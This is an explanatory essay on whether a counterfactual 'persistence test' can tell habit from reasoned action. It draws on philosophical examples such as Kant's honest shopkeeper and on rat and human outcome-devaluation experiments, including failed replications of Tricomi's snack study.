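A reminder is most likely to suppress habits like the one with the parking brake. Suppose Martin's habit is one of these, and a reminder from Ruth as he leaves the house cuts the chance of his buying the paper from habit from 0.9 to 0.3. If he has the motive instead, the chance is still 0.1. If he then stays at home, the probability of habit is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or 0.44, close to the tester's starting value of 0.50. The reminder has dealt with the worry about ignorance, but it has also made Martin's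 staying at home weak evidence.

A habit like the one with the cookies would survive the reminder, but it is harder to tell from a motive. Someone who still feels drawn to the cookies after thinking about them seems to want them, and it is natural to say he eats them for pleasure. The tester can remove his excuses one at a time and see whether he stops on an ordinary evening, or when only cookies he dislikes are left. If he keeps eating and changes the excuse, the excuses were not his reasons.

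### The honest shopkeeper

Kant's example of an honest shopkeeper raises the general question of whether what people would do in other circumstances settles why they act as they do in these. Kant held that an action has moral worth only if the person does it from duty. A shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers a fair price because cheating them would be bad for business does the right thing, but her action has no moral worth. Keith Simmons (1989), in *Kant on Moral Worth*, adds that she may well deal unfairly with customers once she has cornered the market. He compares two principles she might act on, "I shall always be honest in my dealings with others" and "I shall always give the right change in competitive circumstances". Both lead her to give the right change while she has competitors, so the tester would want to see what she does when she has none.

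If the shopkeeper corners the market, honesty stops paying, but cheating also starts to pay, or pays better than before. If she then cheats, she may have been honest only for profit, or she may have been honest from duty until the temptation became too great. A cleaner version would remove the profit in honesty without adding much profit in cheating. But a shopkeeper who cared only about money would then have little reason to do either, and might give the right change out of habit.

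The case becomes harder if the shopkeeper is moved by both duty and profit. Richard Henson (1979), in *What Kant might have said*, pointed out that a dutiful action can be overdetermined, meaning that more than one of the motives present would have been enough to produce it. He distinguished two things Kant might have meant by moral worth. The first is like a favourable fitness report on a soldier, and requires only that respect for duty was present and would have been enough by itself, whatever other motives were there. The second is like a citation for bravery in battle, and requires that the person acted from duty without help from inclination. The fitness report model amounts to a persistence test, since it depends on whether the shopkeeper would still have been honest without the profit.

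Barbara Herman replied in 1981 that a sense of duty may be strong enough to produce an honest act without the profit motive, but too weak to outweigh that motive when the two conflict. Whether duty "would have been enough" therefore depends on which circumstances one imagines. If it had to be enough in every possible circumstance, hardly any honest act would have moral worth, and if the shopkeeper took a huge bribe next year, that would count against the change she gave today. According to Benjamin Ferguson's summary in *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, Herman proposed instead that an action has moral worth if duty is its primary motive. Noa Latham objected that it makes no sense to say someone has several motives for an action but is moved by only one.

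Latham's objection seems too strong. Davidson had already argued that people can have a reason for what they do without acting for it, and Simmons describes a parent who feeds her child from love but has also adopted a principle of beneficence, which she is ready to act on if love should fail. If one day she felt no love and fed the child anyway, a tester would conclude that her feeding the child had never depended on love, and therefore that she had not been doing it from love, when in fact she had. Similarly, a hospital's lights stay on in a power cut because it has a generator, but this doesn't show that the generator was powering them the day before.

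Removing both motives fixed the test for Martin's crossword, but it does not help here. Suppose the parent acts from both love and duty every day. She would go on feeding the child if either motive disappeared, and would stop if both did. Now suppose she acts only from love, and duty would move her only if love disappeared. The test would give the same results. So even a tester who knew everything she would do in other circumstances could not tell from that alone why she acts in these. Other evidence might settle it, such as what she thinks about as she cooks, or whether she does more than duty requires, like cutting the toast into shapes.

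Kant also describes a philanthropist whose own sorrow has deadened his sympathy for others, and who then helps people from duty alone. Some readers take Kant to mean only that this is the first time *we can know* that the man acts from duty. *Motivational Overdetermination as an Objection to Kantian Deontology* reports that Henson rejected this reading because he found no support for it elsewhere in Kant. Whatever Kant meant, the reading describes the persistence test rather well. The man's behaviour in his grief is evidence about why he helped people before, but it does not make duty his earlier motive. The evidence is also inconclusive, because his sense of duty may have begun to move him only when his sympathy failed.

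### Whether habit and reason are rivals

Several philosophers reject the assumption, made so far, that habit and reason are competing explanations. The calculation about Martin, for example, assumed that exactly one of them was true. In Douskos's example, Helen stays at her usual London hotel because she is fond of it, a reason she would not have without the habit. Douskos adds that she may feel safer there even though she knows that the other hotels are in safer areas. He thinks habits often work this way, by making some considerations prominent in deliberation and silencing others. If so, discovering Helen's reason does not rule out habit as an explanation of her choice.

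The best reply separates what Helen's choice depends on now from how it came to depend on it. Suppose new owners refurbish the hotel and replace the staff, and Helen knows it will no longer feel like home. If she books somewhere else, fondness was her reason, but if she books it again, something other than fondness explains her choice, perhaps a more automatic kind of habit. A tester who gets the first result can accept that the fondness grew out of the habit, but must stop inferring from the fact that Helen acted for a reason that she did not act from habit.

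Hornett goes further and claims that people who act from habit always act for a reason, which is the familiarity of what they are doing. On his Familiarity View, a habit is a tendency to do something in a certain kind of situation because it is the familiar thing to do there. A feeling of familiarity makes the person aware of this reason. Familiarity counts in favour of an option because people know what it will be like. Bert's usual diner may be worse than the two cafés he is considering, but it will not surprise him. The feeling need not be pleasant, since familiar things can seem stale. It can also be mistaken. On Hornett's account, a man who takes out his latchkey at a friend's door does so because this wrongly feels like the familiar thing to do there.

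If Hornett is right, people who act from habit always act for some reason. The test can still work, because the tester can treat familiarity as one more reason. Saying that the injured runner reaches for her shoes from habit then means that she does it because it is familiar, not in order to run. The injury still separates these explanations, because she can no longer run but reaching for her shoes is as familiar as before. The tester can also vary familiarity by itself. Suppose that the newsagent moves to a new shop in the next street while Ruth still wants her paper. If Martin goes to please her, he will go to the new shop, but if he goes because the trip is familiar, he may end up outside the old one.

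Familiarity may also not be much of a reason in the cases that matter most to a tester. The night-watchman had nothing unknown to fear from leaving Brett's light on. Hornett could answer that a weak reason is still a reason, even when other reasons outweigh it. But then the feeling of familiarity seems to explain the action more than the reason does.

Owens's objection is almost the opposite, since he thinks a habit can make sense of an action without supplying a reason for it. He describes Sarah as well as Chris, who kept his trunks on at the beach. At a party, Sarah meets a writer whose book she has just read, and he asks her about a chapter she disliked. The truth will hurt him, will not improve the book and may damage her career. She thinks "I'm no liar" and tells him she had some reservations. Owens supposes she sees no benefit in doing so and has not weighed what to do. He still denies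 that she acts mindlessly, because she would not follow the habit if she thought truthfulness had no value.

A tester who knew that honesty would do no good here, and saw Sarah be honest anyway, would say that she acted from habit. Owens would agree, but it would not follow that her values played no part. To test that, we can ask whether Sarah would still have told the truth if she had come to believe that truthfulness was a pointless convention. If she would, her values do not control her habit. If she would not, she respects truthfulness in acting, and respecting it can be the point of an action as much as achieving a result can. Owens would resist this last step, because he thinks that Sarah values the habit without treating that value as a reason for this particular act. His view may therefore need a category between habit and motive, which his own counterfactual would identify.

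Kalis and Ometto question the test on different grounds. They follow Elizabeth Anscombe, for whom an action is intentional if the agent knows what she is doing and why without having to observe herself. A cook reaching for an onion can say that she is going to chop it for a risotto, and that the risotto is for Christmas dinner, even if she thought none of this beforehand. Her knowledge of how each step serves the next lasts throughout the action. Kalis and Ometto think this knowledge makes the action intentional, rather than an earlier mental event that caused it. Habitual actions can therefore be done for reasons too.

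They apply this to the runner with the injured knee. Even if she has decided to give up running, she reaches for her shoes for a reason as long as she could answer, while reaching, that she wants to go for a run. If she is startled when she remembers her knee, they think she is surprised by the situation, not by what her hands are doing. On their view, a conflict with her earlier intention might show only that she has changed her mind, or that she needed someone to question her before she remembered the intention. The persistence test would then label as habit something she did in order to run.

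People's answers to such questions are not always reliable. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose among identical pairs of tights and then explained their choice by differences in quality that did not exist. Kalis and Ometto reply that these people were right that they were choosing the pair they thought best, even though they were wrong about the tights. That seems fair, but it also means that an honest answer to "why?" leaves open whether the action would have continued without the purpose the person gives, which is what the persistence test is meant to establish.

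The tester can ask the runner the same question and then see what she does next. If she says "I'm going for a run", remembers her knee and puts the shoes down, her purpose was guiding her as soon as she had the facts in mind. Kalis and Ometto then have a good case for saying that she was acting for a reason, though a mistaken one. But if she says she can't run today and has no idea why she is putting her shoes on, yet keeps tying the laces, she has no answer to the question, and Anscombe's criterion also implies that she is not doing it for a reason.

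## Animal experiments in which the reward loses its value

Experimenters can't ask a rat why it is pressing a lever, the way a tester can ask the injured runner why she is tying her laces. But they can control what the rat learns about the lever and the food it brings, and then make the food worthless to the rat. This method, called outcome devaluation, is psychologists' usual way of telling habits from goal-directed actions.

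### Why the rat gets no food in the test

Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the usual experiment:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. The experimenter gives the rat some pellets without the lever, then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. The rat comes to dislike the pellets.
3. The rat gets the lever back and the experimenter counts its presses. No pellets arrive, however often it presses.

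Control rats get the same training, pellets and injections, but with the pellets and injections on separate days, so they fall ill without learning to dislike the food. If the rats with the aversion press less than the control rats, the injections alone cannot explain the difference.

Experimenters have to devalue the reward away from the lever. If the rat fell ill just after pressing, the illness might punish the pressing, and the rat would press less even if it didn't know what the lever produced.

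The final stage is an *extinction test*, in which the action brings no outcome. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat that pressed from habit would get pellets it now found disgusting, and after a few of these it would press less. It would then look like a rat that had known from the start that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Without pellets, the rat cannot learn this by pressing and has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are bad.

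Any rat will eventually stop pressing a lever that brings no reward, so the experimenter has to compare the two groups rather than look for a fall in pressing. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that rats stop pressing so quickly that researchers have to reward only some presses during training, which makes the rats persist longer. The method is therefore poorly suited to habits that are rewarded every time, such as reaching for a light switch.

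The experimenter knows much more about the rat than a tester could know about Martin and his newspaper. She knows how often it has pressed the lever and what it got, and she can keep the lever and the chamber the same. She can also offer it a pellet to check that it now dislikes pellets. The rat is unlikely to have hidden goals in a bare chamber, although it might press the lever because there is nothing else to do. But she cannot find out how the action seems to the rat once it notices what it is doing, as one could with Butterfill's dismayed exerciser.

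### The first results and Dickinson's explanation

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press for sucrose pellets and then paired the pellets with illness. The rats pressed less in the extinction test, which suggested that they had been pressing to get the pellets. A graph from Dickinson's 1985 paper, which Butterfill uses in his lecture *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Action*, shows a stricter comparison. All the rats had earned one food by pressing and received another without having to press. Those that learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that learned to dislike the free one. Having a food aversion was therefore not enough to explain the result.

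However, the rats did not stop pressing altogether. Dickinson later wrote that he and Adams had thought the remaining presses might be habitual. Butterfill concludes that "habitual" and "goal-directed" describe processes rather than actions, and that both processes probably contribute to a rat's pressing. If so, a partial fall in pressing would show that the rat's wish for the food mattered, but not that it was the only influence.

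Adams (1982) found that if rats had much more training first, learning to dislike the pellets no longer reduced their pressing. Dickinson argued in 1985 that this happened because the rats had stopped experiencing a connection between how fast they pressed and how much food they got, and not because practice itself turns an action into a habit, as people commonly think. A well-practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it never finds out what pressing more or less would do. He also reported that rats could become insensitive to devaluation after only a little training if the experimenter made that connection weak from the start.

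Researchers can weaken the link between how fast a rat presses and how much food it gets by choosing a *reward schedule*, the rule for when a press produces food. On a *ratio schedule*, food depends on the number of presses. On an *interval schedule*, it comes with the first press after a certain time has passed. Suppose one press in 20 produces a pellet on average. A rat that presses 10 times a minute gets a pellet every two minutes, and one that presses 40 times a minute gets two pellets every minute. If a pellet instead becomes available after an average of 30 seconds, and the rat presses at random moments, it gets about 1.7 pellets a minute at 10 presses a minute and about 1.9 at 40, so pressing four times as fast produces only 14 per cent more food. As Dickinson's explanation predicts, interval schedules generally produce insensitivity to devaluation sooner than ratio schedules do.

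### Making the food free

The experimenter can also leave the food as attractive as ever and break its link with the action. This is the other way to defeat a reason, and psychologists call it *contingency degradation*. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* follows the psychologist Hammond in describing what the animal has to estimate as two probabilities, that of the outcome if it acts and that of the outcome if it does not. The difference between them measures what pressing achieves:

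P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a rat has a 0.05 chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses and no chance when it doesn't. If the experimenter now delivers free pellets with a 0.05 chance in every second without a press, pressing no longer improves the rat's chance of getting a pellet. The rat still likes the pellets as much as before. A goal-directed rat should press less, while one pressing out of habit should continue.

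A difficulty with this test is that pellets keep arriving, so the rat can learn about the new arrangement while it is being tested. It may also press less because it is full or busy eating. One solution is to train the rat to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, and then make only one of the foods free. A rat that keeps track of consequences should mainly cut back on the action that earned that food. But Watson and colleagues report that habits do not emerge when rats learn two actions with two different outcomes, so this better-controlled test may prevent the habit it is meant to detect. They also note that researchers mostly use devaluation instead.

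### How much practice makes a habit

Later experiments have supported Dickinson's doubt about practice. In one experiment from Bouton's laboratory, rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone played. They pressed 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and hardly at all outside it. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 earned pellets, devaluation still reduced their pressing. Rats that could press freely throughout a session had become insensitive to devaluation after about 360 pellets.

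Bouton's group then noticed that their rats had earned a pellet in only about half the tones. When the group made every tone bring at least one pellet, without changing the total number of pellets, the rats did become insensitive to devaluation. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to an action once its reward is predictable, and that an action becomes habitual when it gets little attention.

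This does not fit well with a simple version of Dickinson's explanation, because these rats pressed and got food during the tone and did neither in the silence, so they had plenty of experience of the two going together. Predictability cannot be the whole explanation either. When Bouton's group used the lever as the cue, by pushing it into the chamber at the start of each trial, the rats became insensitive whether or not every trial produced food. Bouton says he does not fully understand the difference.

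Insensitivity can also develop very quickly when the cue is the lever's insertion. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), 13 rats earned a reward with their fifth press each time the lever appeared. To devalue the reward, the researchers let the rats eat their fill of it before the test. This reduced their pressing after one training session but not after six.

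Other animals have practised for months without becoming insensitive to the reward's loss of value. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats learned to press for alcohol on a ratio schedule. Drinking alcohol beforehand reduced their pressing after 50 sessions and again after at least 100, although individual rats changed in different directions between the two tests. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that goal-directed control seemed to grow with training. We would expect this on a ratio schedule if Dickinson was right about the connection between pressing and food. It is harder to reconcile with Adams's result, because Adams had rewarded every press, which makes the connection as close as possible.

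Longer sequences of actions can also stay goal-directed. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* (2022), 12 rats learned a sequence in two sessions a day for ten days, while another 12 had one. The extra practice did not make the sequence habitual.

Overtraining therefore makes rats insensitive to devaluation fairly reliably in some experimental setups, especially those with one lever, one food and an interval schedule, but often fails to do so in others. The number of repetitions alone is a poor guide to whether a rat has a habit.

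### New surroundings and surprises

An action that is habitual in one place may not be habitual elsewhere. In *Contextual control of instrumental actions and habits*, Thrailkill and Bouton (2014) studied how moving rats to a different chamber affects their lever pressing. As Bouton summarises the evidence, habits weaken after such a move, but goal-directed actions carry over well.

In a later experiment by Steinfeld and Bouton, rats learned to press in one chamber and then practised for much longer in another. The experimenters made the pellets repulsive in both chambers so that the rats would have the aversion in either place. The rats still pressed as much in the chamber where they had practised longest as if they liked the pellets. They pressed less in the original chamber and, in a further experiment, in a third chamber where they had never pressed before.

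Taking Martin to an unfamiliar town may therefore both remove the cue for his walk to the newsagent and lead him to think about what he is doing. If he then stops buying papers that nobody wants, he could still have been buying them from habit at home.

A surprise can also make rats sensitive to devaluation again. Bouton describes rats that had practised until devaluing their food no longer affected how much they pressed. Half of them then had one session in which their usual grain pellets changed to sucrose, or the reverse. When the experimenters later devalued the original food, these rats pressed less for it, while the other rats did not. Bouton concludes that forming a habit interferes with goal-directed control without erasing it, contrary to a recent model by Perez and Dickinson.

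He also suggests that some experiments may have failed to find habits because something in the procedure switched the animals back. This is plausible, since letting a rat eat its fill before a test could have that effect. But without separate evidence in each case, the same suggestion could explain away any failure.

The same animal can press the same kind of lever for the same food in a goal-directed way in one setting and habitually in another. Watson and colleagues describe an experiment by Gremel and Costa in which mice showed this pattern when they worked on a ratio schedule in one setting and an interval schedule in the other. The question of whether a particular mouse is "habitual" would therefore have no single answer.

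### Damage to the striatum

The dorsal striatum is a region deep in the brain that helps control actions. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged its outer part, the *dorsolateral striatum*, in rats and gave them training that normally produces a habit. Devaluation still reduced these rats' pressing, but not that of undamaged rats. Damage to the inner part, the *dorsomedial striatum*, makes pressing insensitive to devaluation. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, cite several later studies in which actions also remained sensitive to devaluation after researchers disrupted the dorsolateral striatum.

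This result supports the view that two processes can control the same action. Brain damage would be unlikely to remove insensitivity if it resulted only from tiredness, confusion or forgetfulness. The rats with dorsolateral damage could evidently still learn that pressing brought pellets and use that knowledge after the pellets lost their value.

Damage to the *infralimbic cortex*, part of the prefrontal cortex, can keep a rat's actions goal-directed despite long training, so researchers have often regarded this region as necessary for habits. But Bouton's group found that switching it off with drugs suppressed a heavily practised action that they had classed as goal-directed using a devaluation test. The region may therefore matter for well-practised actions of either kind, in which case activity there would not show that an animal was acting from habit.

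### Inferring habit from no effect

A fall in pressing after the food loses its value is positive evidence that the animal was acting for the food. Experimenters usually infer habit from finding no reliable difference between animals for which the food has lost its value and animals for which it has not, but an experiment can fail to find a difference for many other reasons.

An experiment can fail to find a significant effect of devaluation because it used too few animals. Suppose that devaluation reduces pressing by one standard deviation, which is a large effect. With ten rats in each group, a standard statistical test at the 5 per cent level would miss the effect about 44 per cent of the time. If the experimenter initially thought habit and goal-directed control equally likely, finding no significant difference would raise the probability of habit only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.44), or 0.68.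 With 30 rats in each group, the test would miss the effect only about 3 per cent of the time, and the probability would rise to 0.97. Watson and colleagues note that animal studies are often too small. They add that the length of the test can affect the result, because the groups usually differ most in the first few minutes, before the unrewarded pressing dies out.

Rats may also keep pressing after devaluation because they have not learned enough yet. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of 10 or 11 rats on an interval schedule for 2, 8 or 16 days. Devaluation reduced pressing after 8 days, but not after 2 or 16. Two days is very little time to form a habit, so insensitivity alone is not enough to identify one.

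A rat may also keep pressing because the devaluation did not work. Long training gives it more practice at pressing, but also more pellets to eat while hungry. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), Dickinson and colleagues trained hungry rats and then tested some of them when they were no longer hungry. After moderate training, these rats pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets while not hungry, presumably because they had to discover that the pellets were less appealing in that state. After longer training, even this experience did not reduce their pressing. A second experiment traced the difference to how many pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, rather than to how much they had pressed. The rats trained for longer may therefore have kept pressing because their liking for the food was more lasting, rather than because their habit was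 stronger. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) argues that weak devaluation can also mislead experimenters who study people.

Experimenters can check whether the devaluation worked by measuring something else it should change. For *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021), Bar Or and Klavir trained mice to press a lever for a reward and recorded how often they checked the place where it arrived and how often they licked there. After long training, devaluation no longer reduced their pressing, but it still reduced their checking and licking. So the mice had learned that the reward was bad. They might still have forgotten what the lever produced, since they could stop licking without remembering that.

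Another of Bouton's experiments deals with this possibility. His group trained rats until pressing became a habit, then gave some of them an aversion to the pellets. Just before the test, some rats with the aversion and some without it unexpectedly received a different kind of pellet in their home cages. Among these rats, those with the aversion pressed less than those without it, but there was no such difference among the other rats. The surprise could not have taught the rats which pellets the lever produced, so they must have known this already. The rats that had no surprise had the same training and presumably knew it too, but they went on pressing, much as Sperber's man goes to the fridge although he knows that the beer is gone.

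Researchers can also look for positive signs of habit. If a cue triggers an action, the action should be tied to that particular cue. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) reports this together with insensitivity to devaluation. Mugan and colleagues describe a different sign in rats that run through a maze and turn left or right for food. At first the rats often pause at the turn and look both ways. After long practice they run the same path almost without hesitating, but they start pausing again when the experimenter changes which turn leads to food without signaling the change.

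## Laboratory experiments on habits in people

In devaluation experiments on people, psychologists can tell participants that a reward has become worthless and ask them afterwards what they knew. Psychologists expected long practice to make people insensitive to a reward's loss of value, as it had with Adams's rats. One well-known experiment found this effect, but most attempts to replicate it have failed.

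### Pressing for a snack after eating one's fill

In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) had 32 hungry volunteers press buttons for M&Ms and corn chips while lying in a brain scanner. An abstract picture showed which food was on offer, and a yellow square showed which button to press. The food came on an interval schedule, as in many of the animal experiments, and became available every ten seconds on average. Half the volunteers had two eight-minute sessions in one day. The other half had four sessions a day for three days, which gave them six times as much practice. Everyone then ate one of the foods until it was no longer pleasant, and went back into the scanner for a three-minute extinction test.

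The volunteers with one day of practice now pressed less for the food they had just eaten than for the other. Those with three days of practice pressed about equally for both, although they too said the food they had eaten had become less pleasant. During those three days, part of their putamen, in the striatum, had responded more and more strongly to the pictures. This area roughly corresponds to the dorsolateral striatum in rats, whose pressing stays goal-directed when it is damaged. A prefrontal area whose activity rose as a reward approached showed no clear change with practice. Tricomi and colleagues suggest that people may remain aware of what an outcome is worth even when habit controls what they do.

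The two groups also differed in how recently they had heard the instructions. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report that Tricomi's volunteers heard only on the first day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a food. The one-day group took the test that same day, and the three-day group two days later. So the longer-trained volunteers may have kept pressing partly because they thought they were supposed to.

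### Failures to produce habits by practice

De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits by giving people more practice. The last two experiments closely copied Tricomi's, but without the scanner.

| People | Practice compared | What they worked for | How it lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Avoiding a shock to either wrist | The experimenter disconnected one wrist |
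| 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Avoiding a loud noise in either ear | The experimenter removed one earpiece |
| 43 | 32 and 160 trials per picture, for the same people | Pictures of coins worth points | A "stock market crash" made some coins cost points |
| 64 | One day or three days | M&Ms and corn chips | People ate their fill of one |
| 51 | One day or three days | M&Ms and popcorn | People ate their fill of one |

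In every experiment, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value, and longer practice did not reliably change this. In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the other wrist. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of practice, since people with 48 trials per signal adjusted less well than those with 4, but people with 96 trials did not.

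In the first snack experiment, the three-day group pressed 8,642 times on average during training and the one-day group 1,897 times. After participants had eaten their fill of one snack, pressing for it fell by 0.40 presses a second in the three-day group and by 0.24 in the one-day group. If practice had made the pressing habitual, it should have fallen less in the three-day group. A Bayesian comparison favoured a model with no effect of practice by about four to one, which is moderate evidence.

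Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration*, repeated the snack experiment with 306 people in five samples at four laboratories. The team included Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, and it registered its main analysis in advance. People in all five samples pressed less for the food they had eaten their fill of, and the amount of practice had no reliable effect in any of them. The team then combined its results with those of the earlier snack experiments, for a total of 402 people. Devaluation had an effect of 0.54 standard deviations after short practice and 0.41 after long practice. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance, so practice may still have a small effect that these experiments could not detect.

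The scanner does not seem to explain why Tricomi's result was different. In *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain* (2023), 123 people did the task in a scanner, and again those who had practised for three days adjusted about as much as those who had practised for one. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports that breaking the link between the action and its reward, instead of devaluing the reward, also revealed no sign of habit after three days of practice.

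Perhaps three days of practice is too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 18 to 254 days to form one, with an average of 66. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) adds that laboratory practice is usually crammed into long sessions, in a place unlike those where people normally form habits. But *The degraded contingency test* cites earlier research in which habits were hardly stronger after several weeks of practice than after a few days. It also cites response-time experiments that seem to detect habits after only three days. If they do, the usual tests may be missing habits people have already formed.

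### Whether people still wanted the snack

Individuals in the study by Pool and colleagues differed greatly, which the averages don't show. A statistical model sorted the 306 people into 94 who clearly cut their pressing for the devalued snack and 212 who changed little or not at all. The second group made up about two thirds of the people with one day of practice and slightly more of those with three. Pool and colleagues suggest that the task may produce habits so quickly that most people already have one after a day, in which case further practice would add little.

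*The evaluation of devaluation* suggests instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they would not have to eat it straight away, so they could earn some for later. They may also have wanted a good score, or preferred pressing a button to doing nothing. To rule out saving food for later, the researchers had people press for pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. They then announced that every gold bar would now reduce the person's earnings.

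This time the same kind of model put 71 of the 107 participants in the group that clearly adjusted, and even the other 36 mostly adjusted somewhat. People with more practice seemed more likely to adjust clearly, since 40 of the 52 with three days of practice were in the first group, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the task produces habits in a day. Some of the people classed as insensitive never pressed for gold during the test. They were misclassified because they had pressed so little beforehand that their pressing could hardly fall.

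In the new experiment, people who found the devalued outcome less unpleasant also adjusted less, with a correlation of 0.32. In Pool's data the correlation was 0.20. Both results support the explanation, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Ratings on a short scale are a crude measure of wanting, so the true relation may be stronger. Still, these results are not enough to conclude that everyone who kept pressing in Pool's experiment did so because they wanted the snack.

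People can also pursue a goal that the experimenter has left intact. In a common computer task, they press keys to produce pictures of fruit, some of which earn points, and the experimenter then makes some of the fruits worthless. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* (De Houwer, 2019) describes an experiment in which changing the value of the fruits had no effect on key presses but changing the value of the points did. People were apparently still pressing the keys to get points, even though the presses had looked habitual.

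### Stress and obsessive-compulsive disorder

Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf (2009) found that people under stress were more likely to keep responding for a food after eating their fill of it. *The evaluation of devaluation* reports that Buabang and colleagues later devalued food with a bad taste, and that both stressed and unstressed people rejected it. Schwabe and Wolf's stressed volunteers may therefore have kept responding because eating their fill had not made the food unattractive enough.

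Pool and colleagues also looked at everyday stress in the 199 people who had completed questionnaires about it. Among people with little anxiety and worry, longer practice did make pressing less sensitive to devaluation. Anxious people's pressing seemed insensitive to devaluation even after one day of practice. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and *The evaluation of devaluation*, which used the same questionnaires, found no such pattern.

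Even if stress reliably made people more likely to keep responding for a worthless outcome, the effect would have two possible explanations. Stress might strengthen a cue's influence on behavior, or it might make people worse at using what they know about outcomes.

Research on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which drives people to repeat actions such as washing or checking, faces the same difficulty. De Wit and colleagues summarise several experiments by Claire Gillan, a co-author, and others. In one, patients and healthy volunteers learned to avoid shocks. After three trials with each signal, the groups did equally well when one of the shocks could no longer occur. After another 30, the patients responded more often than the volunteers to avoid the shock that could no longer occur. It looks as if patients form habits faster.

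In another experiment, patients learned which key to press for each picture, then had to stop responding to pictures whose outcomes had become worthless. They kept responding to those pictures more than healthy people did. But the patients who did worst tended to be those who knew least about which response earned which outcome. How well they knew which response went with which picture made no difference.

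This finding suggests another possible explanation, that the patients' habits are no stronger than anyone else's. A patient who does not know that the left key earns the worthless coin has no reason to stop pressing it. She is like Martin when he has not heard that Ruth no longer wants the newspaper. Other patients may know what each key earns but have trouble using this knowledge when they have to act.

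The correlation does not rule out strong habits, however, because poor knowledge could be a result of habit. Somebody who begins responding automatically to the pictures early in training has little need to learn what each response earns. The shock experiment is also ambiguous, because practice may have given both groups equally strong habits that only the healthy volunteers could override. De Wit and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because brain scans linked the patients' persistence to unusual activity in the caudate, an area involved in goal-directed control, and showed no difference in the putamen.

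### A month of practice on a phone

One way to choose between the readings is to measure, without using devaluation, how quickly patients form habits. In *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, Banca and colleagues had patients and healthy volunteers use a phone app to practise sequences of finger movements every day for a month. They had expected the patients to become automatic sooner. Both groups learned the sequences equally well and became automatic, and one reviewer noted that the patients had taken longer to do so. This counts against the idea that people with OCD form habits unusually fast, at least for sequences of movements.

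The researchers then let people choose between a practised sequence and an easier alternative. Both groups tended to choose the alternative when it paid more. When it was only shorter, the patients were more likely than the volunteers to perform the long, practised sequence.

A second reviewer objected to calling the sequences habits. People can perform a fluent sequence deliberately, as a skill, and the reviewer thought insensitivity to the outcome distinguishes a habit from a skill. When money was at stake, the participants switched to the better-paid alternative, which suggested that they had no such habit.

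Banca and colleagues replied that the sequences met other published criteria for habits, because people performed them quickly, in a fixed form and as a single unit. They also objected to defining habits by insensitivity. The choice between money and the familiar sequence had also taken place in a new setting. They eventually adopted the reviewer's term "procedural habits", but maintained that the disagreement was about words and did not change their findings.

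The disagreement affects what the findings show about persistence. A month of practice could make someone good at performing a sequence and also give them a tendency to start it whenever the app opens. Douskos's conditions for habit require repetition but not insensitivity to outcomes, so that tendency could be a habit under them. But how quickly and smoothly someone performs the sequence does not show whether they would start it when it had no point.

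The patients' preference for the longer sequence is closer to a persistence test, since that sequence took more effort and earned no more. But the researchers accept that the familiar sequence may have become valuable to them in itself. If so, the patients resemble Helen, who is fond of her usual hotel.

### Responding before there is time to think

*The evaluation of devaluation* describes how Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tested habits by controlling how long people had to prepare a response. People learned four pairings of a picture with a response, and practised them either in one session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the pictures. When people had very little time, those who had practised for four days were more likely than the others to give the old response. With more time, the extra practice made no difference, because people could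 give the new response.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that after long practice the old response is ready 0.4 seconds after the picture appears, while working out the new one takes 0.7 seconds. A person who has to respond at 0.5 seconds will give the old response, but at one second the same person will give the new one, and an observer will see no trace of the habit. Someone with little practice will often have nothing ready at 0.5 seconds and will have to guess.

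*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports a similar pattern when people switched between two sets of learned responses. When they responded after about half a second to a second, those with more practice were more biased towards the set they had practised most. At 2.5 to 3 seconds, the bias had largely disappeared. The researchers conclude that long practice had created a habit and had not simply weakened goal-directed control, since weak control should have caused mistakes at the longer times too. That seems right if weak control means making more mistakes however long people have. But if long practice had made people slower to use the new rule, they would also have made mistakes early and recovered later.

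An ordinary persistence test sets no time limit, so people can have a habit and never show it. Suppose that unhurried people stop a pointless action 95 per cent of the time if they have a habit, and 98 per cent of the time if they don't. A tester who initially thought the two equally likely would, after seeing someone stop, lower the probability of habit only from 0.50 to 0.49. The tester would still learn that the person can take account of the action's point when there is time. Martin can do that too, but when he turns back at the front door he is on his way out.

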